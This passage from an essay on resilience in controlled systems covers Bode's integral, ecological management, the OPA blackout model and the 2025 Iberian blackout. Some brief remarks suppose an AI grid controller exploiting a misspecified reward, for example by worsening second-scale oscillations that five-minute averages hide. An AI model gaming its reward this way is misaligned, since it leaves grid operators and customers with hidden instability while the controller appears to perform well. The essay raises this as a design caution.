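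The law holds only if the loop is stable with the controller on and its response fades faster than in inverse proportion to frequency. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, work through a loop whose response fades more slowly than this. Its integral is $-\pi/2$, so the controller damps more than it amplifies. Most physical loops contain enough lags to meet the second condition at high frequencies.

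An equivalent rule holds for a manager who acts once a year on last year's figures. Annual figures cannot show anything faster than a two-year cycle, so there is no high-frequency range in which to hide the dirt. Take an invented example in which the phosphorus load departs from its average each year by an independent random shock $d_t$ with a variance of 1. An operator who dislikes abrupt changes carries over a fraction $k$ of last year's departure, so this year's is

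$$y_t = d_t + k\,y_{t-1}$$

With $k = 0.5$, a shock of 1 is followed by departures of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, whereas before, it would have vanished after a year.

| Fraction carried over ($k$) | Variance of the change from year to year | Variance around the average | Two-year swings multiplied by | Very slow drifts multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
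| 0.9 | 1.05 | 5.26 | 0.53 | 10 |

An operator who judges the policy by year-to-year changes will see steady improvement down the table, even as the load moves further from its average and stays away longer. The slow fluctuations grow so much because they occupy a narrow range of frequencies. In a linear system, halving every fluctuation with a period under about six and a half years would multiply the slower ones fivefold on average.

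### Unstable and nonlinear systems

In an unstable system, a small departure grows unless someone corrects it, as with a broomstick balanced on a hand. The integral is then positive:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i p_i$$

where each $p_i$ is the rate at which one of the unstable motions grows. The controller must amplify more than it damps, and the excess rises with the speed of the instability.

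Stein applied this to the X-29, an experimental aircraft that its designers made unstable to improve its aerodynamics. At some speeds the instability grew at a rate of 6 per second, and the hardware responded reliably only up to about 40 radians per second. The total is $6\pi$, or 18.8, which spread over 40 radians per second means amplifying disturbances about 1.6-fold on average before the controller has damped anything. Adding the required performance at low frequencies raised the smallest possible amplification to about 1.75-fold, too high to meet the usual safety margins. Several teams searched for an acceptable controller and none found one, so the aircraft flew under a special exemption. Because the teams used automated design tools, they didn't see the limit until late in the process. The same could happen to engineers who hand the search to a learning algorithm.

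Every controller has a maximum force, so a large enough push will move an unstable system too far for the controller to correct, even if the system recovers quickly from small pushes.

Lakes, fisheries and savannas are nonlinear, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no theory for them is as complete or clear as Bode's. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) uses information theory to extend Bode's integral to some nonlinear systems. Many others behave almost linearly when disturbances are small, so the integral approximately describes them near their usual state. It cannot locate a threshold, because crossing one takes the system far from that state. Bode's integral is therefore an analogy for the three simulated ecosystems, one that makes the growth of slow fluctuations unsurprising. The earlier collapse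 is a separate result from the simulations.

### What smoothing conceals

Managers learn how a system works partly by seeing it in different conditions, and they lose that chance if they hold it in one condition. Carpenter and colleagues apply this even to precaution, since a manager who permits only what has worked before gathers no evidence about anything else.

Control engineers know that data from a controlled system may not show how it would behave without control. Suppose a pump corrects the water level in a tank. At the next step, the level's departure from its target will be $a$ times the present departure minus $b$ times the pump's correction. If the controller always sets the correction equal to the present departure, the data determine only $a - b$. The pairs $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.6$ and $a = 1.2$, $b = 0.9$ both predict that each departure shrinks to 30% of its size at the next step,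 so no amount of data from normal operation can distinguish them. If the pump fails, the departure shrinks by 10% a step when $a = 0.9$ but grows by 20% a step when $a = 1.2$.

This matters most for adaptive controllers, which estimate a model of the system while controlling it. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), the estimates fail to settle on the true values when signals vary too little. Small perturbations can then set off "bursting", in which a loop that looked well behaved suddenly swings. The paper adds that this can happen in any system that someone tries to identify and control at the same time.

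The usual remedy is to disturb the system on purpose. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) proposes a test signal that shrinks toward zero as the estimates improve. The controller learns more slowly than it would with a constant signal, and if the signal shrinks too quickly, the controller never learns the true values. An AI controller that trains only in a simulator does not run this risk directly. But its engineers may well have checked the simulator against records from a plant that someone was already holding steady, and such records cannot show how the plant behaves without control.

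Smoothing can also hide warnings. A system's fluctuations often grow larger and slower as it nears a threshold, and early-warning indicators are based on these changes. A manager who suppresses the fluctuations makes the indicators less reliable.

Carpenter and colleagues also argue that systems lose their capacity to cope with stress if they never meet it. Their examples come from irrigation. In Australia's Goulburn-Broken catchment, farmers specialised in high-value crops and adapted well to the market and climate swings affecting them, while salt built up in the groundwater and brought the whole region close to a threshold. The Pumpa irrigation system in Nepal was also well adapted to familiar fluctuations but vulnerable to long-term change. Both cases involve specialisation as much as smoothing, so they support the point only loosely.

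It is also unclear how far the point extends to machines. Muscles and immune systems strengthen with use, but electrical transformers do not. A disturbance can still reveal an existing fault in an engineered system, such as a backup pump that will not start, but operators can get much of the same benefit from scheduled tests.

### Why warm-blooded animals thrive

Holling saw that his argument went too far, because if suppressing variation always led to collapse, people could not manage nature at all and would have to return to being "children of nature". He looked for a counterexample and found one in birds and mammals, which keep their body temperature within a narrow range.

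The example led Holling to narrow the original claim. He concluded that reducing variability does lower resilience "in that part of the system being regulated", but the animal as a whole can still do well. He gives two reasons for this.

Holling described an overlap among the mechanisms that regulate temperature, all of which stay sensitive to changes in it. He found the same pattern among the 35 species of insect-eating birds that help to control the spruce budworm. Some take a modest share of the insects at almost any density and others take a large share over a narrow range, so their combined effect holds up when individual species fluctuate. He compared this to an investor's diversified portfolio. The agencies in his case studies pursued efficiency instead, which gradually cut them off from what they were regulating.

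The other reason is that a steady, high body temperature gives the animal speed and stamina in both heat and cold, which opens up habitats that a cold-blooded animal cannot use. The variation has moved from inside the body to outside it, where the animal meets a wider range of conditions. Holling thought this more than made up for the loss of internal resilience. He noted that designers of high-performance aircraft also work at the edge of instability. *Motifs, Control, and Stability* (Doyle and Csete, 2005) makes the same point about rockets. A toy rocket's large fins keep it stable but add drag, while a modern launch rocket does without that stability and relies on active control.

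Warm-blooded animals show that tight control doesn't have to fail, but they are a less reassuring model for infrastructure. They spend ten times as much energy on metabolism as cold-blooded animals do, so they are a poor example of efficiency. Their control also evolved while an enormous number of badly regulated animals died, whereas a country has only one grid. As Stein puts it, "you eject or you die" when the controller of an unstable aircraft fails.

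### Voltage, water level and price

Voltage should not be left to vary like the grass in a savanna, because equipment needs it to stay within limits. Some of the reduction in variance that an AI controller achieves is therefore beneficial. Claims about the dangers of such control are inferences, because Carpenter and colleagues simulated ecosystem managers, and Bode's integral strictly applies only to linear loops, while most learned controllers are nonlinear.

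Much depends on which variance the reward penalises. Penalising changes from one step to the next favours small steps and long drifts, as in the bottom row of the table. Penalising distance from a target makes the controller correct those drifts, which kept grass plentiful on the simulated savanna, but the amplification then tends to appear at higher frequencies. If the reward uses five-minute averages of voltage, the controller could worsen oscillations lasting a few seconds without losing any reward. The equipment supporting a steady voltage may also have little capacity left, which the voltage reading alone would not show.

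Holding water steady in one place can move the variation to another. A reservoir kept at a constant level has to release water as fast as it arrives, so every flood passes downstream in full. To protect the towns below it, the reservoir's level has to rise and fall. Levees keep a river's ordinary fluctuations off the surrounding land, and the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Don't fence me in* describes how whole communities have settled on former floodplains as a result. When a levee breaks, the flood does far more damage than the routine ones did. Most of the added harm comes from what people built because the water had been steady, and measuring the water level would not reveal it.

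There is some economic evidence for this effect in prices. Carpenter and colleagues cite research on central banks, whose policies reduce the short-term variance of economic indicators but increase it over the long term. Smoothing a price also removes information that buyers would have used. An AI controller that held the hourly price of electricity constant would spare customers some high bills but give them no reason to use less when power was short.

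## Whether the ecological lesson holds for power grids

The strongest evidence that the lesson from managed forests applies to power grids comes from simulation. Dobson, Newman and colleagues argued in *An Initial Complex Systems Analysis of the Risks of Blackouts* (2002) that preventing small blackouts can make large ones more common. They began with a forest, where the mechanism is easier to see.

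In their simulation, trees grow at random, lightning sometimes sets one alight, and the fire may spread to its neighbours. Growth and fire balance out, so the density of trees settles around a steady average. The researchers then added a fire brigade that put out most small fires. The forest became denser, and when the brigade missed a fire or several started at once, the blaze was too big for it to stop. Large fires were clearly more frequent than without the brigade. The simulation assumes that unburned trees become fuel for later fires, which some researchers dispute for real forests.

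### The OPA model

Dobson and colleagues then built a model of a grid, which they called OPA after the institutions involved. Each simulated day goes as follows:

1. Demand grows by 0.005%, or about 1.8% a year, and also fluctuates at random.
2. Power companies add generating capacity if the spare capacity has fallen below a set share of demand.
3. Lines fail at random with a fixed probability.
4. The program finds the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits of the remaining lines. It treats a unit of unmet demand as 100 times as costly as a unit of generation, so it cuts customers off only as a last resort.
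5. Any line within 1% of its limit counts as overloaded and may fail. If one does, the program recalculates the flows, which can overload other lines. The cascade ends when no more lines fail.
6. After a blackout, engineers raise the limit of every line that overloaded during it.

Blackouts correspond to the fires, because they trigger the upgrades that relieve the lines. Growing demand raises the loading and upgrades lower it, until the grid settles at a level where blackouts of all sizes occur. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, meaning that the system's own dynamics hold it near a critical point, where a small disturbance can set off a response of almost any size. If real grids work this way, extra capacity brings only temporary relief, since demand grows until the lines are as heavily loaded as before.

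The researchers tried two remedies on a network of 190 nodes, each over 80,000 simulated days, or about 219 years. Without either remedy, the largest blackouts took out 43 lines. Making overloaded lines 15 times less likely to fail, which is roughly the effect of higher emergency ratings, eliminated blackouts of more than 27 lines but raised the total number of blackouts by 9%.

In the other experiment, no line could fail until at least 30 were overloaded. This represents operators who can handle a few overloads but not many. Blackouts of fewer than 30 lines disappeared, and larger ones became much more common.

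Dobson and colleagues present both results as warnings, but the results are not equally bad. Eliminating the largest blackouts while having 9% more blackouts overall looks like an improvement, especially since the researchers themselves think large blackouts carry much of the risk. But they did not calculate the total risk under either remedy.

The experiment with the skilled operators is much closer to the case of the fire brigade, and the model's rules suggest why it turned out badly. OPA upgrades a line only if it overloads during a blackout. When operators prevent the small blackouts, the lines involved get no upgrade while demand keeps growing. A company could avoid this by upgrading every line its operators had to relieve. The AI agents that researchers train on test grids to clear overloads before they spread could likewise make a grid more fragile over decades if planners took the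 lack of blackouts as a sign that the lines were adequate.

Spare generating capacity also helped in OPA, but only once it exceeded the typical daily fluctuation in demand. Blackouts then became rarer, but the remaining ones were larger on average. *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, a 2011 follow-up study by Newman, Carreras and colleagues, concluded that a remedy can reduce blackouts of every size while leaving the ratio of large to small ones unchanged. Suppressing small blackouts makes large ones more frequent in absolute terms only in some cases.

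### Why large blackouts can carry most of the risk

Whether that trade is bad depends on how the total harm divides between large and small blackouts. In official records of North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998, Dobson and colleagues found that doubling the size of a blackout only about halved its probability. They thought the 15 years of data suggested this pattern but did not prove it.

Suppose that 1,000 blackouts each cut off more than 100 megawatts (MW) of demand, and that the number above any given size is inversely proportional to that size. Then 900 of them are between 100 and 1,000 MW, 90 are between 1,000 and 10,000 MW, and nine are between 10,000 and 100,000 MW. If the cost of a blackout is proportional to its size, these three groups have the same total cost. But larger blackouts tend to last longer, so cost may grow faster than size. If it grows as size to the power of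 1.5, each group costs about three times as much in total as the group below it.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. If the number of blackouts instead halved with every extra 100 MW, only about two of the 1,000 would exceed 1,000 MW, and a 10,000 MW blackout would practically never happen.

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, extended the data to 2006 and corrected the recorded sizes of four large blackouts. On the western grid, the chance of exceeding a given size fell roughly in inverse proportion to size. If cost grows as size to the power of 1.5, their best rough estimate, blackouts above 1,000 MW carried about 12 times the total risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. The ratio drops to a little under three if cost is proportional to size. Neither figure includes indirect costs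 such as social disorder, which can be very high in a large blackout.

These estimates depend heavily on a few events. The largest western blackout in the data cut off 30,390 MW. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the entire western grid raised the ratio from 12 to 55.

Averages are also unreliable for the same reason. The true mean size of a western blackout above 100 MW was about 1,500 MW, but Carreras and colleagues calculated that a one-year mean would come within 500 MW of this only 15% of the time, and a ten-year mean only slightly more than half the time. A grid company that cut its margins too far could easily go a decade without seeing the mistake in its blackout figures.

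### Do grids drift towards a critical point?

Researchers broadly agree that the distribution of blackout sizes has a heavy tail, but they disagree about why. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that blackout sizes alone cannot identify the cause, because large and small blackouts that were unrelated to one another could produce the same distribution. The case for self-organised criticality therefore requires evidence about how blackouts affect later ones.

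Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, analysed the same records up to 2002 and confirmed the heavy tail. But they also found that about 30% of blackouts happened in July and August, and that long gaps between blackouts were more common than they thought self-organised criticality allowed. Carreras and colleagues replied that the gaps depend on when storms and faults strike, not on how the grid responds, and showed that random triggers with a slowly changing rate fit the data. This answers the objection but adds no evidence that grids organise themselves.

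A better test is whether blackouts are correlated over long periods, as they should be if each one prompts upgrades that affect the next. Carreras and colleagues measured this with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 when past and future blackouts are unrelated and higher when they are positively correlated. For the amount of power lost, the exponent was 0.60 on the eastern grid, which is a mild effect, and 0.46 on the western grid, which shows no clear effect.

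In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) offer a simpler explanation that involves no self-organisation. When line failures split a grid into islands, an island with too little generation has to cut off customers, and the number depends mainly on the size of the largest city there. City sizes have a heavy tail, so blackout sizes do too. When the researchers replaced the city sizes in their simulation with uniformly distributed ones, the heavy tail in blackout sizes disappeared. In a model of the German grid, about 90% of blackouts involved a single split even when the lines were heavily loaded, which does not look like a long chain of small failures.

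Nesti and colleagues' theory implies that spare line capacity has only a modest effect on the largest blackouts. With the city sizes they used, their formula gives about 29% fewer very large blackouts if lines run at up to 70% of their emergency limits instead of 90%, provided the grid breaks up the same way. They would rather invest in local generation and storage that keep customers supplied during an outage. Dobson's group is also sceptical of extra capacity, but because it expects demand to use it up.

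In *Trends in the History of Large Blackouts in the United States* (2008), Hines, Apt and Talukdar adjusted for growing demand and found that large blackouts had not become rarer between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. This trend is consistent with demand continually absorbing the benefit of upgrades, but also with the upgrades being aimed at the wrong problems.

OPA leaves out voltage, protective equipment and human error. In the model, engineers strengthen a line only after a blackout, whereas real planners forecast demand and have to satisfy the N-1 rule in advance. The drift towards a critical point may depend on this simplification, so for now it is a reasonable hypothesis, although the heavy tail is well established.

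### Ecosystems and grids compared

Fisheries, rangelands and lakes lost resilience in several ways, some of which depend on biology and some of which could occur in any managed system. The case for applying the ecological lesson to power grids therefore does not depend only on self-organised criticality.

| Feature | Ecosystem | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Managers often find one by crossing it | Engineers calculate many limits beforehand |
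| Response to overload | Organisms die or move away | Protective devices disconnect equipment, often within a fraction of a second |
| Recovery from collapse | Years, decades or never | Usually hours or days, by written procedure |
| Source of slow change | Growth, competition and evolution | Decisions by owners, regulators and customers |
| What uses up spare margin | Growth of fuel, pests or competing species | Growth of demand and trade, or postponed investment |

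The analogy is weakest on recovery. A collapsed grid resembles a separate regime in that it does not come back by itself, because most large power stations need electricity to start. But operators have procedures for restarting it. After the Iberian blackout of 2025, Spain and Portugal restored their transmission grids in about 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, although several attempts to restart regions from within failed. The Newfoundland cod fishery, by contrast, took 32 years to reopen commercially. A grid collapse does not bring the long loss of output that makes ecological collapse so damaging, unless it destroys equipment that takes years to replace.

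Protective devices prevent damage to transformers and generators, which is much of the reason restoration takes only hours, but they also spread cascades.

Grids do not evolve by themselves, but people fill spare margin much as plants fill spare ground. Weron and Simonsen noted that about half of North American generation was being sold on wholesale markets over ever longer distances, which put unprecedented flows on lines. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) suggests that companies may have brought grids to a critical loading by upgrading them in small steps to keep up with consumption. A regulator can forbid this kind of adaptation by reserving margin for emergencies so that traders cannot use it, but no rule can keep dead wood from accumulating.

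The problem with the fixed fishing quota applies fully to power grids, because it does not depend on biology. Any device whose output does not respond to the state of the grid can let a small disturbance grow in the same way.

Power grids can also lose resilience in much the way that steadily grazed land loses its drought-resistant grasses. A market that pays only for energy gives no advantage to a power plant that also steadies the voltage. If that plant costs more to run, it will operate less often, and its absence will not matter until a disturbance. But the grid's owners can reverse this by paying for voltage support or requiring it from other plants, which is far easier than restoring lost soil.

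### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 that day the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Its final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (March 2026), calls the event Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Excessive voltage caused it, whereas earlier cascades typically spread through overloaded lines.

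Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. A surplus of it raises the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded lines produce it, so voltage tends to rise when lines have capacity to spare.

Two bouts of oscillation passed through the grid in the half hour before the collapse. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes the first to faulty controls at an unnamed solar plant. *Modern system, modern rules* (Kritzinger, 2026) stresses that interactions among electronic devices can produce such oscillations even if every device works properly.

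Operators damped the oscillations with a standard procedure. They cut exports to France and reconnected ten high-voltage lines. Bialek notes that the reconnection reduced the average loading, but both measures raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off some reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in most of Europe for a grid of this type. Then large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and the voltage rose again. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 MW followed within two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

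As generation fell, an automatic defence system disconnected customers to balance supply and demand. It worked as intended, but its designers had built it for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers left the lines even more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose again. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations show that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

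This sequence counts against equating resilience with spare line capacity. Running the lines at lower load was the safe choice in the five-line example at the start, but in Spain it helped cause the blackout. An AI controller rewarded for low line loading and damped oscillations would have been rewarded for taking the same steps as the operators. OPA could not have simulated this blackout, because its power-flow calculation leaves out voltage.

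### What the investigation blames

Reserves of reactive power were scarce, and the panel's simulations show that larger ones could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine. The voltage limits also left little margin between permitted operation and disconnection. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had set the protection too low.

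But much of the missing reserve existed and was idle. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) estimates that about 58% of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff had to switch the rest on by hand and did not have time. Wind and solar plants could have helped too, but Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. This was another fixed quota, and a worse one, because a plant that cut its output also absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up. Portugal required such plants to help control voltage, and Bialek notes that it had no voltage problem of its own until Spain's collapse brought down the Portuguese grid.

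The evidence for cost-driven dispatch is weaker. Only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, fewer than usual according to Bialek, and few of them were in the south, where the cascade began. Strategic Energy Europe reports that a Spanish government inquiry blamed the low availability of such plants that day rather than a lack of them in the country. The grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that it had scheduled enough plants but that some had failed to control voltage as the rules required.

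The panel's findings partly support the operator. Several large conventional generators supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for falling short. Power Magazine also lists market-driven schedule changes, which cause fast swings in output, among the contributing factors. Prices therefore mattered, mainly through the lack of a penalty for poor voltage control, but the simplified diagram of causes that ENTSO-E presented to the press does not list an operator's choice to run fewer plants to save money.

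Kritzinger, who works at the think tank Agora Energiewende, comes closest to an ecological reading. She argues that Spain's stability margins had gradually eroded, and that similar episodes had passed without a blackout because the margins were just wide enough. This resembles the raft whose basin shrinks as its load slowly grows. In Spain, the mix of generators changed slowly, and the rules for controlling voltage did not keep up.

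The shrinking margin was also hard to see. Operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. The voltage reading looked acceptable a minute before the cascade began.

The ecological account is wrong about the role of optimisation in the blackout. Nobody had removed the reserves to pursue a single target, as the ranchers and forest managers had removed natural variation. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that Red Eléctrica had identified the gap in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. Slow regulation, poor compliance and manual switching explain more of the blackout than any drive for efficiency, although such a drive could exhaust the same reserves.

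Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against the operator and several power companies. The expert panel recommended that operators examine every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation to find faulty settings before a crisis. In OPA, the lines that skilled operators rescued never received such scrutiny.

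## How resilience is measured

Measuring resilience requires specifying what should keep working, which disturbances the system should withstand, and over what period. On the day of the 2025 blackout, the Spanish grid would have scored well on withstanding oscillations, badly on withstanding a rise in voltage, and fairly well on speed of recovery.

Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen (2026) argue in *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world* that the right measure of resilience depends on the system, the disturbance and the aspect of recovery that matters. The measures they list include how far conditions are from a tipping threshold, how far the system is from the edge of its basin of attraction (the states from which it would recover), how long it takes to return after a disturbance, and how long random shocks would take on average to push it out of the basin. Engineers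 often measure lost service instead. Which of two systems is more resilient can depend on the measure used.

### Return time and distance to a threshold

Return time measures engineering resilience. Near equilibrium, a small departure $x_0$ usually shrinks exponentially:

$$x(t) = x_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

The return time is $1/\lambda$, after which about 37% of the departure is left. An analyst can estimate it from a model or from records of the system recovering from small disturbances, which are plentiful in most systems. But a fast return does not mean that a system can withstand a large disturbance, as Holling's example of warm-blooded animals showed.

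Distance to a threshold is the gap between the present pressure on a system, $\mu$, and the pressure at which its present regime disappears, $\mu_c$:

$$d = \mu_c - \mu$$

The pressure might be a harvest, a nutrient load or the demand on a grid. Finding $\mu_c$ takes a trustworthy model or the experience of having crossed it. Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen use a standard model whose threshold follows from a few lines of algebra. Without differences between places, the state $y$ changes at the rate

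$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y(1 - y^2) + \mu$$

When $\mu = 0$, the system has a desirable regime at $y = -1$ and an undesirable one at $y = 1$, with the edge between their basins at $y = 0$. As $\mu$ rises, the desirable equilibrium and the edge move towards each other. They meet at $\mu_c = 2\sqrt{3}/9$ (about 0.385), and above that value only the undesirable regime remains.

At $\mu = 0$, the system tips if the pressure rises by more than 0.385 or if a sudden push exceeds 1.0. At $\mu = 0.30$, the pressure can rise by only 0.085, but a push still has to exceed about 0.45 to tip the system. A manager who expects demand to grow slowly needs to know how far the pressure can rise, while one who expects storms needs to know how large a push the system can withstand.

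A single distance to a threshold can also be too simple a measure. When Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen let conditions vary from place to place, their model had a series of thresholds, and crossing one could tip part of the system and leave the rest unchanged. The figure for the threshold may itself be wrong. Some Spanish generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, so the real margin was smaller than the rules implied.

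### Basin stability

A model of the Amazon rainforest shows how badly return time can mislead. It comes from Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, which brings more rain, so a forest can keep itself going in a fairly dry place if it covers enough of the land. Let $C$ be the share of land under forest and $C_{\text{crit}}$ the smallest share that supports new growth. Then

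$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \begin{cases} r(1-C)C - xC & \text{if } C > C_{\text{crit}} \\ -xC & \text{if } C < C_{\text{crit}} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the growth rate and $x$ the death rate. The forest settles at a cover of $1 - x/r$, and it returns there from small losses at the rate $r - x$. Neither expression contains $C_{\text{crit}}$, which the model assumes will rise as the climate dries.

Suppose $r$ is 0.05 and $x$ is 0.01 a year. The forest then covers 80% of the land and has a return time of 25 years, whether $C_{\text{crit}}$ is 20% or 75%. If $C_{\text{crit}}$ is 20%, the forest can recover even after fires reduce its cover to 25%. If $C_{\text{crit}}$ is 75%, a fall to 74% is enough to turn it into savanna.

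Menck and colleagues therefore proposed measuring basin stability, the probability that a system returns to its present regime after a random disturbance:

$$S_B = \int \mathbf{1}_B(x)\,\rho(x)\,dx$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the probability density of being knocked into state $x$, and $\mathbf{1}_B(x)$ is 1 if that state lies in the basin and 0 if it does not. To estimate the integral, an analyst draws $N$ disturbed states at random, simulates each until its outcome is clear, and counts the number $M$ that return. The estimate is $M/N$, with a standard error of

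$$\sqrt{\frac{S_B(1-S_B)}{N}}$$

With 500 runs, the error is below 0.023. This error does not grow with the number of variables in the system, so the method suits large networks, although each run may take longer.

Measuring rare failures takes many more runs. If one disturbance in 1,000 is fatal, estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value requires about 100,000 runs. This matters for infrastructure, where much of the risk may come from rare events.

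Basin stability also depends on which disturbances the analyst includes. Take the same forest at 80% cover, with $C_{\text{crit}}$ at 50%. If a disturbance can leave any cover from 0% to 100% with equal probability, basin stability is 50%. If it instead removes up to 40 percentage points of cover, with every amount equally likely, basin stability is 75%, and if it removes up to 20 points, 100%. A basin stability figure therefore means very little unless the assumed distribution of disturbances is reported with it. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) says this distribution should reflect what is known about which disturbances are likely.

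Menck and colleagues also applied the measure to networks that have to stay synchronised, as the generators on a grid do. Randomly connected networks scored best on the usual linear measure. Basin stability fell exponentially as connections became more random, so regular networks, in which each node connects to its neighbours, scored better on it. The grids of the western United States, central and northern Europe, and the UK lie between the two extremes. Menck and colleagues conjecture that this reflects a compromise between the two kinds of stability. But they simulated abstract oscillators rather than generators, so the evidence about real grids is indirect.

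A run counts as a success in this calculation even if the system passes through a dangerous condition on its way back. A simulated grid might swing through voltages at which real equipment would disconnect, then settle and count as stable. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) extends the measure to account for what happens during the return, including how long it takes. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping* (2020) lists other variants, such as survivability, that focus on a desired part of the range of possible states.

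Some basins have such intricate edges that rounding errors determine where a run ends. Schultz and colleagues tested this on a driven pendulum with a fractal boundary between its basins. Changing the numerical precision changed where individual runs ended but barely affected the share of runs ending in each state. In a more extreme mathematical example, where every part of one basin has pieces of the others arbitrarily close by, the estimates varied by up to 50%. Schultz and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation at lower precision and checking that the two estimates differ by less than the sampling error.

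The larger practical obstacle is the need for a model, since nobody can put a real national grid into 500 random states. *Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data* (2021) examines the use of records instead. Records of ordinary operation are a weak guide, because a system that has always stayed near the middle of its basin has produced little data about the edge.

### Lost service

Lost service is the area between normal and actual performance during a disturbance. If $Q(t)$ is the service at time $t$ as a share of normal, the loss is

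$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \bigl(1 - Q(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

where $t_0$ is when service first falls and $t_1$ is when it returns to normal. The calculation needs a record or simulation of an actual disturbance, along with an estimate of what service would otherwise have been.

A short, deep outage at a water utility can cause the same total loss of service as a long, shallow one. In the deep outage, service drops to 40% and recovers steadily to 100% over 10 hours. The loss is the area of a triangle, $0.6 \times 10 / 2$, or 3 hours of full service. In the shallow outage, service drops to 80%, stays there for 15 hours and then returns to 100% at once. The loss is $0.2 \times 15$, also 3 hours.

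| Measure | Deep outage | Shallow outage |
|---|---|---|
| Lost service (hours of full service) | 3 | 3 |
| Time to full recovery (hours) | 10 | 15 |
| Lowest service | 40% | 80% |
| Area with the shortfall squared (hours) | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The deep outage was milder when measured by recovery time. But if the utility has to shut down completely when service falls below 30%, the deep outage came within 10 percentage points of that threshold, while the shallow one stayed 50 points above it. Squaring the shortfall before adding it up captures some of this difference, but squaring is an arbitrary choice. Reporting the lowest service level alongside the area is simpler and loses less information.

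Some power engineers divide a disturbance into phases in which performance falls, stays low for a while and then recovers. They call the resulting curve the "resilience trapezoid" because of its shape. Measuring each phase separately helps an operator see whether to invest in preventing the fall or in speeding up repairs.

A measure of lost service leaves out near misses. Episodes similar to the one that caused the Iberian blackout had occurred earlier without causing a blackout, so they would have added nothing to the total. A grid can therefore have a perfect record by this measure while its safety margin is shrinking.

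### Early-warning indicators

Early-warning indicators are meant to detect a shrinking margin without a model of the threshold. They depend on critical slowing down, the tendency of many systems to recover more slowly as they approach a threshold. Suppose that each year a fraction $a$ of the previous year's departure from equilibrium remains, and a random shock with variance $\sigma^2$ is added. The variance of the departures is then

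$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1 - a^2}$$

and the correlation between one year's departure and the next is $a$. As recovery slows, $a$ rises towards 1, and both quantities grow.

The fishery with a fixed quota behaves this way. Its stock can sustain a quota of up to 100, and the table shows what happens as the quota approaches that limit. The table gives variance relative to that of the yearly shocks.

| Fixed quota | Sudden loss of fish that causes collapse | Correlation from year to year ($a$) | Years for a small departure to halve | Variance of the stock |
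|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 707 | 0.72 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 90 | 316 | 0.87 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.96 | 17 | 12.8 |

Scientists would have ample warning if they knew these figures exactly, but they have to estimate them from a short record, and the estimates are least reliable when the danger is greatest. With a correlation of 0.96, each year's stock is nearly the same as the last, so by a standard approximation, 50 years of data provide about as much information on the variance as two independent observations.

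The indicators can also rise when no threshold is near. More violent weather increases $\sigma^2$ and therefore the variance, even though the system recovers as fast as before. Slow cycles in the weather raise the correlation, and so does a cautious manager. In the earlier example, the operator who carried over nine-tenths of each year's departure in phosphorus load raised both the correlation and the variance, although the system was linear and had no threshold.

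Even a fairly accurate indicator produces mostly false alarms if few of the systems it monitors are near a threshold. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lakes are near a threshold, and an indicator detects 90% of these but also gives an alarm for 10% of the others. It raises 108 alarms, 99 of them false. Requiring a stronger signal for an alarm would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the lakes in danger.

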